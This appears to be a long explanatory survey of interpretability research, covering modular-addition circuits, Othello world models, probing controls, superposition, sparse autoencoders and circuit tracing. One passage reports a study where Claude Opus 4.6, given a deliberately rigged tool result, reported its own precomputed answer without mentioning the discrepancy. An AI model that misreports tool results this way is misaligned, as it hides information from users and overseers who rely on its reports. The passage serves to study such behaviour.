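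The full network makes up for these blind spots by combining several circles. It also has three extra circles, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle are close together. These extra circles are easy to see in the network's codes for the numbers, but on their own they produce the right answer for only 16.7% of sums, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. Like the checkerboard in the early majority rules, the extra circles contribute little, but Zhong and colleagues suspect they were useful earlier in training.

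When the researchers varied how much attention could depend on the input, networks switched abruptly from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched later. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for future study.

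### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. The paper examined the input to each neuron in the first hidden layer just before the nonlinearity. This input is the sum of two waves, one depending on a and the other on b. If the two waves have the same offset in every neuron, the neurons for one frequency depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. The possible sums fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the neurons preserve both points separately, and the possible combinations form the surface of a doughnut. A clock would produce a thin circle at this stage.

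Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs with both fixed and standard attention, including in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only a simpler network that received the codes for the two numbers side by side produced the doughnut. Adding the matching coordinates of the two points turns the doughnut into the disc, so they regard both shapes as versions of one solution. After examining hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

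This is good evidence against the clock as a description of the first steps, but it doesn't invalidate Nanda's experiments, which concerned the activations after the nonlinearity. Those activations contain the cosine and sine of the total, and the network's answers depend on them. Zhong's measurements of the outputs still stand, though a difference in geometry before the nonlinearity can't explain them. The disagreement resembles the one over the majority rules GKL and GP, which looked very different in pictures until someone compressed their tables.

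McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a broader unification based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. A network does something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to the groups on all the circles. This works even for prime numbers such as 59 and 113, where the exact theorem cannot split the problem.

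The proposal explains why a handful of circles is enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that with m circles of random frequency on a clock with n hours, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The highest possible score is m. For a 90% probability and a lead of a tenth of the maximum (δ = 0.1), the formula requires six circles for 113 hours and only ten for 12,769 hours. The researchers also replaced first-layer neurons with pure waves in many kinds of networks, and most kept their full accuracy.

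But this description covers more networks by predicting less about each one. It fits both the clock and the pizza, so we can't use it to predict which sums will be hard for a particular network, as we can with Zhong's formulas. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why single-layer networks that learn their own codes for the numbers use only a few frequencies, while those without learned codes use nearly all of them.

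### Two networks that draw the same skull

Weight decay favoured the short solution to clock-face arithmetic. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where training did not favour a short solution. Each network in the paper draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour and brightness. Because each hidden neuron's response depends only on the pixel's position, the researchers could draw that response as a picture too.

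The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures, each drawn by a network, and chose the ones they liked. The site then produced mutated offspring of the chosen networks. There was no target picture, but one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into standard layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

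Their hidden neurons differ. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, but the picture remains a recognisable skull. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patchworks that become symmetrical only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation *fractured*, because it handles one concept in several separate pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one thing affects others that should be independent.

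The comparison is mostly visual. The researchers selected examples that showed both networks at their best, and published all the others. One objection is that individual neurons are the wrong units, since a concept can be a direction across many of them. The researchers therefore looked at other combinations of neurons, and found that the disorder remained. They also moved all the weights together in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activations are divided up, and found that the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways while the copy did not.

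Gradient descent may not cause the fracturing. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley evolved networks towards fixed Picbreeder images, without human choices. These networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that optimizing directly for a target matters more than the search method. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later networks inherited the symmetry. The loss used to train the copy did not reward symmetry itself, because it counted only errors in individual pixels.

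Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might change this, but they had not tried it. Grokking provides some support for the idea, since Nanda's network replaced thousands of memorised answers with circles that work for every pair. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) discusses grokking alongside the Picbreeder networks.

The evidence for fracture in large language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They call this clear evidence of fracture. But the network may have one adding procedure that sometimes receives the wrong numbers, and we can't rule this out from its answers alone. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the fracture could still be there, hidden as it is in the copied skull.

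Studies that look inside language models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite some that found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each applying only within a certain range. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how common fracture is or how much it matters. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines one possible harm of fracture, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new, but its examples also come from Picbreeder.

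### When several explanations pass the same test

Changing the weights of the two skull networks makes them easy to tell apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can agree on all the observed data but disagree under intervention. Two results from 2025 show that the usual standards do not guarantee that even many interventions will leave a single explanation.

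Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (parts of a network that perform a task) could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different sets of directions in the network.

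A made-up example shows how this can happen. A network must answer yes if exactly one of two switches is on. It has four hidden units, each of which outputs 1 under one condition and 0 otherwise:

- P: the first switch is on and the second is off
- Q: the second switch is on and the first is off
- R: at least one switch is on
- S: both switches are on

The network calculates P + Q + R − S and answers yes if the result is at least 1. One investigator removes R and S, finds that every answer is still right, and concludes that the network detects one switch without the other. A colleague removes P and Q, also finds every answer right, and concludes that the network detects at least one switch but not both. Each has found a circuit that reproduces the network's answers, but comparing totals would show that both circuits are incomplete. When exactly one switch is on, each circuit alone gives 1,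 while the full network gives 2.

Méloux and colleagues point to one such remedy, a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Their own method works only for tiny networks, so we can't use it to learn how many explanations would remain for a large network with a varied task.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem that would remain even with a perfect record of interventions. It concerns causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the 12-hour clock first calculates the ordinary total, 14, and then subtracts 12. The investigator needs a map that translates the network's activations into values of the total and back. If the investigator changes the total from 14 to 15 and translates that change into activations, the network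 should answer 3. If all such predictions hold, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. As long as the activations still distinguish one pair of inputs from another, an unrestricted map can recover the 9 and the 5, add them itself and report 14, even if nothing in the network represents 14. To change the total to 15, the map can look up activations that make the network answer 3. Very powerful probes have the same problem, and interventions do not remove it.

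Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with assumptions about how networks encode information. One such assumption is that the encoding is linear. Allowing only linear maps prevents the map from doing most of the computation, but it will miss anything the network encodes in another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match.

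Success also depends on which quantity one looks for. On a single circle, no direction increases steadily from 0 o'clock to 11 o'clock, so a linear search for the size of the total would fail, while one for its cosine and sine would succeed. Nanda and colleagues could choose the right quantities because the waves were visible and the trigonometry was already in textbooks.

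## A model trained on Othello moves: a concept missed until the question was changed

In the board game Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Investigators can use these rules to work out the whole board from the list of moves, so the state of the board seems the obvious thing to look for inside a model trained on those moves.

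In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each move entered the network as one of 60 arbitrary labels, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start full. The network was trained only to predict the next move. It never received a board, a colour or a rule, and nothing in its input showed that square C4 lies directly below B4. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network had no strategy to learn.

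On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The copy's error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

### Probing for black and white

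The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They also probed an untrained network and one trained on a much smaller set of about 140,000 tournament games, a fifth of which they held back for testing. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
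| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes had learned very little about colour. About 53% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

They edited this information to test whether the network used it. Suppose Black has opened with C5, which captures the disc on D5. In the diagram, B and W are black and white discs, and asterisks mark White's legal moves. The board on the right shows the position with D5 changed to white.

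```
      after C5        D5 changed
      3 4 5 6         3 4 5 6
  B   . . . .         . . * .
  C   . * B *         . * B .
  D   . B B .         * B W .
  E   . W B *         . W B *
  F   . . . .         . . * .
```

The change makes C6 illegal and makes B5, D3 and F5 legal. No real game can produce the board on the right, because the first move always captures a disc. If the network uses what the probe reads, an edit that makes the probe report a white disc on D5 should change the predicted moves in exactly this way.

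To make such edits, Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activations instead of the weights until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated the edit in each later layer because those layers also use the activations for earlier moves in the list, which still carry information about the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

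Across 1,000 boards that could occur in a game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across 1,000 impossible boards, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible boards are the stronger evidence, since the network cannot have memorised the right moves for a board that no game reaches. The edited activations also meet Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong, because they misrepresent the game and the network predicts moves that fit the misrepresented board.

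### The same board in different words

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network, this time for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). The table follows two squares through the start of a game.

| Moves so far | Next to move | E5 | D4 |
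|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | black, mine | black, mine |
| C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| C5, C4 | Black | black, mine | white, theirs |
| C5, C4, E3 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |

The disc on E5 stays black, but its label changes every turn. The disc on D4 changes colour twice after the first move, but its label stays the same because each time it belongs to the player who has just moved.

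Linear probes on the same network reached an accuracy of up to 99.6% with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels.

The linear probe failed because it can only add readings with fixed weights, while finding a disc's colour requires multiplying two readings. Suppose one reading is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and the other is 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A black disc gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), whose product is 1, and a white disc gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1), whose product is −1. For each colour, the two cases average to (0, 0). Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for both colours, so no threshold can separate them.

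A probe with a hidden layer can identify the colour. The two readings add up to 2 or −2 for a black disc and to 0 for a white one, so the absolute value of the sum distinguishes the two. On this account, the hidden layer in Li's probe converted "mine" and "theirs" into the colours the researchers had asked for.

Nanda and colleagues steered the network with the new directions, which confirmed that it uses them. To change a disc's owner, they added the direction for "mine" or "theirs" in every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and Li's more complicated method did about as well. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Some parts of the network's attention used only the current player's moves, and others used only the opponent's.

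The network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", which suits the task better than the colour labels the researchers first used. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so one rule in these terms covers both players, while a rule in terms of colour needs separate versions for Black and White. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions".

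A linear probe can fail because the concept is absent, because it has a complicated form, or because the investigator gave the probe the wrong labels. In Othello, the nonlinear probe's results suggested that the linear probe was missing something, and the rules of the game supplied correct labels for either way of describing the board. Without a known structure to compare against, an investigator would have had trouble knowing that the model represented the concept in different terms.

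Sometimes it isn't clear which concepts to look for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but one who had the law of gravity in mind would look for the squared distance and find it represented linearly. They also found a direction in the Othello model for whether the latest move had captured a given disc, which isn't written in the game transcript. When they subtracted this direction for a captured disc, the model's errors, measured against the board without that capture, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

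### When the probe works out the answer

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn the whole answer from its own training examples, so having a more flexible probe do the translation doesn't necessarily solve the vocabulary problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

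The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be type 17. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
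| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probe's selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have the advantage because word identities are easier to read there, which helps a probe guess the type.

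*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best possible model just memorises the labels. The control does seem to measure memorisation. A probe could do badly on random labels and still compute the real answer from other information in the activations. Li's probe apparently did this when it combined a disc's owner with the player to move.

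For Othello, the untrained network is a more useful control. Its activations still carry some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board from the moves by itself should have done well there too. But the probe got at least 25.4% of squares wrong on the untrained network. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation that turns moves into a board, even if the probe did the last step.

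A good control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, so they detected something besides position.

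### A world model or many partial rules?

A *world model* is an internal model of the process behind the data. In the debate about Othello, the term covers two claims. The first is that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The second is that it works out the board by a general procedure, as a person would, instead of with many rules that each cover a few squares. The editing experiments support the first claim but do not test the second.

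Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the evidence for an internal board to seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They also say that the models learned very similar features, so the board is unlikely to be peculiar to Li's network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, also treats the Othello network as having a hidden model of the rules and the board.

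Studies of individual neurons suggest that much of the model's computation uses partial rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron, found in earlier research, that follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule covers one part of one column, and it is sometimes wrong. For example, if the discs below A4 are all "mine" down to the next empty square, the move captures nothing in that column, and other parts of the network must correct the mistake.

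Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine", which is enough to make C1 a legal move.

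They then switched off the neurons that respond to one such pattern, and compared boards where that pattern made a move legal with boards where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability on 34.4% of the boards with the first pattern and 7.9% of the others. The neurons' behaviour therefore roughly matches their rules. But on about two-thirds of the boards with the first pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

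Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's internal board still changed its late-game moves as predicted, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

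Researchers can test a world model without looking inside the network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first show why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

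Vafa and colleagues' own tests use longer continuations. In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board. A network that tracks the board should therefore allow the same continuations after both, a property they call compression. After openings that lead to different boards, the continuations it allows should differ wherever the legal ones do. They call this property distinction and measure it by recall, the share of real differences the network finds, and precision, the share of the differences it shows that are real.

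| Othello network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues had studied, passes the compression test easily. The tournament network fails, although Li's probes could read much of the board from it. The test is strict, because a pair of openings fails if the network allows even one continuation after one opening but not after the other. A second test gives clearer evidence. Vafa and colleagues replaced an average of one move in ten with a random legal move and let the networks continue. The network trained on random games completed 97% of games legally, but the tournament network completed only 5%.

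The difference could come from the moves or from the amount of data. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so the tournament network rarely saw what happens after a bad one, and it also trained on less than 1% as many games. Either way, a network may lose track of the board in unfamiliar games even if a probe can read the board from it fairly well.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested whether a network would use the board to learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, retrained networks on a small number of labelled games, and looked at the answers for other games. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a Transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating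 equal boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained Transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so Othello training had given no advantage.

This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because retraining changes the weights and can pick up any information in the activations, including the order of the moves. The networks were also weaker than Li's. Vafa and colleagues report that about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal, compared with 99.99% for Li's. But the result is evidence against the common hope that a network which has learned a world model will apply it to new tasks.

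The mistakes in another of their experiments suggest that the networks instead learn mainly what they need to determine the legal moves. When they retrained networks of a different design, called Mamba, to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. The original training would produce this pattern, because it penalises an error about a square only if the error affects the next move.

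*MetaOthello* (2026) offers a way to separate the board from the legal moves. It defines a family of games on the same 8 × 8 board, each with its own starting position and its own rules for which moves are legal and how a move changes the board. Two games could differ only in which moves are legal. A list of moves allowed in both would then produce the same board but different legal next moves, and researchers could check whether a network's activations track the board or the legal moves.

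## Language models: many concepts in shared neurons

Researchers studying the Othello network knew to look for 64 squares, each with three possible states. Nobody has a comparable list of the concepts in a language model. Examining neurons one at a time doesn't produce one, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

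### Three concepts in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), studied networks small enough to show the whole arrangement. Each network receives a list x with the strengths of n concepts, compresses it into a smaller number of activations h, and tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The weights W give each concept a direction, and training adjusts W and the offsets b to make y as close to x as possible.

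Suppose three concepts have to share two neurons. The network can spread their directions evenly, 120° apart: (0, 1) for A, (0.87, −0.5) for B and (−0.87, −0.5) for C. The second neuron responds to all three. To read a concept, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. These −0.5s are interference. With b at zero, the network produces the following:

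| Concepts present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.87, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept comes back perfectly because the ReLU removes the interference. Two at once each come back at half strength, and all three at once cancel out.

The network could instead give A and B a neuron each and drop C. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others. With shared neurons, the expected squared error is 1.5p²(1 + p). If the network drops C and always outputs p, its best guess for C, the error is p(1 − p). When p is 1%, sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 65. The two layouts have the same error when p is 1/3, and dropping C is better above that. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.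 Most concepts in text are like this; few sentences mention snakes, for example, and even fewer mention both snakes and tax law.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines toy networks in which every concept matters equally. A network can keep its concepts' directions at right angles if it represents no more concepts than it has hidden activations. If it represents more, the directions have to overlap, and the network may still leave some concepts out. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows the overlaps in a table, WᵀW, with an entry for every pair of concepts. For the three concepts above, the entries are 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere.

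Large networks have much more room. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. With 25 other concepts active at full strength, the interference in the reading of one concept would typically be only about 0.08.

The evidence that real language models use superposition is less direct. Like some of the toy networks, real networks contain both neurons that respond to one concept and neurons that respond to several, called polysemantic neurons. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two neurons store two concepts at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both concepts, yet the concepts don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less certain about the exact geometry.

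### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap in this way, investigators need to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each set of activations using only a few of them. Researchers record a language model's activations x on a large amount of text, then train the autoencoder as follows:

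1. Encode the activations as a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).
2. Keep only a few strengths above zero. Some versions keep the k largest and discard the rest, while others rely on the penalty in step 4.
3. Reconstruct the activations by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.
4. Change the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … ).

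The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researchers choose its weight, λ. They keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The three directions at 120° add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 0 and 0 give the same activations as strengths of 3, 1 and 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one with a single concept. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strengths of the concepts it finds, because reducing a strength from 2 to 1.95 adds a reconstruction error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Versions that keep only the k largest strengths don't need the penalty, so they avoid this. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses an autoencoder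 of this kind to interpret a Transformer trained on recordings of neural activity.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to apply the method to language models. Training produces numbered directions without names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. They then check how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

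Steering tests whether a feature affects the model as its label suggests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal strength in one of the company's Claude models, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A feature that responded only to the letters of the name would be unlikely to have this effect. But the test doesn't show that the label covers everything the feature responds to, or that the model has no other representation of the bridge.

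### Problems with the list

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many the researchers ask for. In an early Anthropic experiment with a small model, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When the researchers asked for more features, the autoencoder found three for base64: one for digits, one for letters, and one for strings that encoded ordinary text. The longer list may only make finer distinctions, but researchers can't use its length to count a model's concepts.

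A more serious problem is absorption. Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S could stay inactive on a word such as "short". The sparsity penalty can explain this. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the word itself, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would add 2 to the sum in the penalty. A single feature pointing midway between them would produce the same activations but add only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a feature for "short" that includes the initial S, and the general S feature no longer responds to the word. This means an inactive feature is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

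Two newer designs are meant to prevent this. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of the list alone, as well as from the whole list. The first part therefore needs features general enough to work without the later, more specific ones. The other design penalises features that point in similar directions. The combined feature for "short" has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for the initial S, so this penalty would discourage absorption. Neither design guarantees that the features match the model's own concepts.

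Some of the activations also remain unexplained. To measure how much this matters, researchers can replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Even 16 million features therefore left out information that was important to the model's predictions.

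*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises doubts about the labels. An untrained Transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still turns each word into a distinctive pattern of activations. An autoencoder can learn a feature that detects the pattern for "dog", and the label "the word dog" will correctly predict when that feature is active. A high score for the labels may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

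Researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes, and count only the difference between the two results. Steering also helps, because strengthening a "dog" feature in an untrained network won't make it write about dogs. But the labels have to come with these tests, which are hard to do carefully for millions of features.

### Tracing one feature to the next

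Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the model gets from one feature to another. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours transcoders, which address this problem. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few features from a long list, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation.

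Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained transcoders to stand in for a language model's multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a Transformer that process each position in the text separately. They then used this substitute model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features lead from a particular input to a particular output. The method works roughly like this:

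1. Run the original model on a prompt and record how much each position draws from the others.
2. Fix these attention patterns and find which features in the substitute are active.
3. For each pair of features, calculate the direct effect of the earlier one on the later one.
4. Add an "error node" wherever the substitute differs from the original.
5. Remove the least important connections, then change some features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

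With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effects on a feature add up. Suppose an earlier feature has a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature, so it contributes 2. If another feature contributes 0.6 and an error node contributes 0.4, the later feature's total input is 3, and the error node's share, about 13%, is unexplained. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, calculates such graphs and lets users set features to any value to test them.

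Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before it called the tool. This feature affected the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and reported that instead of the tool's result.

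The error nodes make the graph's totals correct for one prompt, but they have no interpretation. Without them, the largest substitute's next word matches the original's on only 50% of prompts, according to the summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. The test is demanding because small errors in early layers affect every later layer. Still, a substitute that fails to match the original half the time can't serve as a general account of how it works, so each graph needs its own interventions. The original graphs also don't explain why attention went where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this by tracing attention patterns back to pairs of features.

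### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Sparse autoencoders find directions that researchers then have to name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead started with the names, using the tokens (words or parts of words) in a Claude model's vocabulary. For each token, they calculated the direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text.

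They began by calculating how a small change to each activation in a layer would affect each activation in the final layer, at the same position and every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for every t′ at or after t

Here ℓ is the layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. To read a set of activations, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token. They call this the Jacobian lens. A direction might make "left" more likely in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging reduces such effects and keeps those that hold across many contexts.

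On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

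The model seems to represent the animal before it works out the number of legs. Swapping animals took effect earlier than swapping answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

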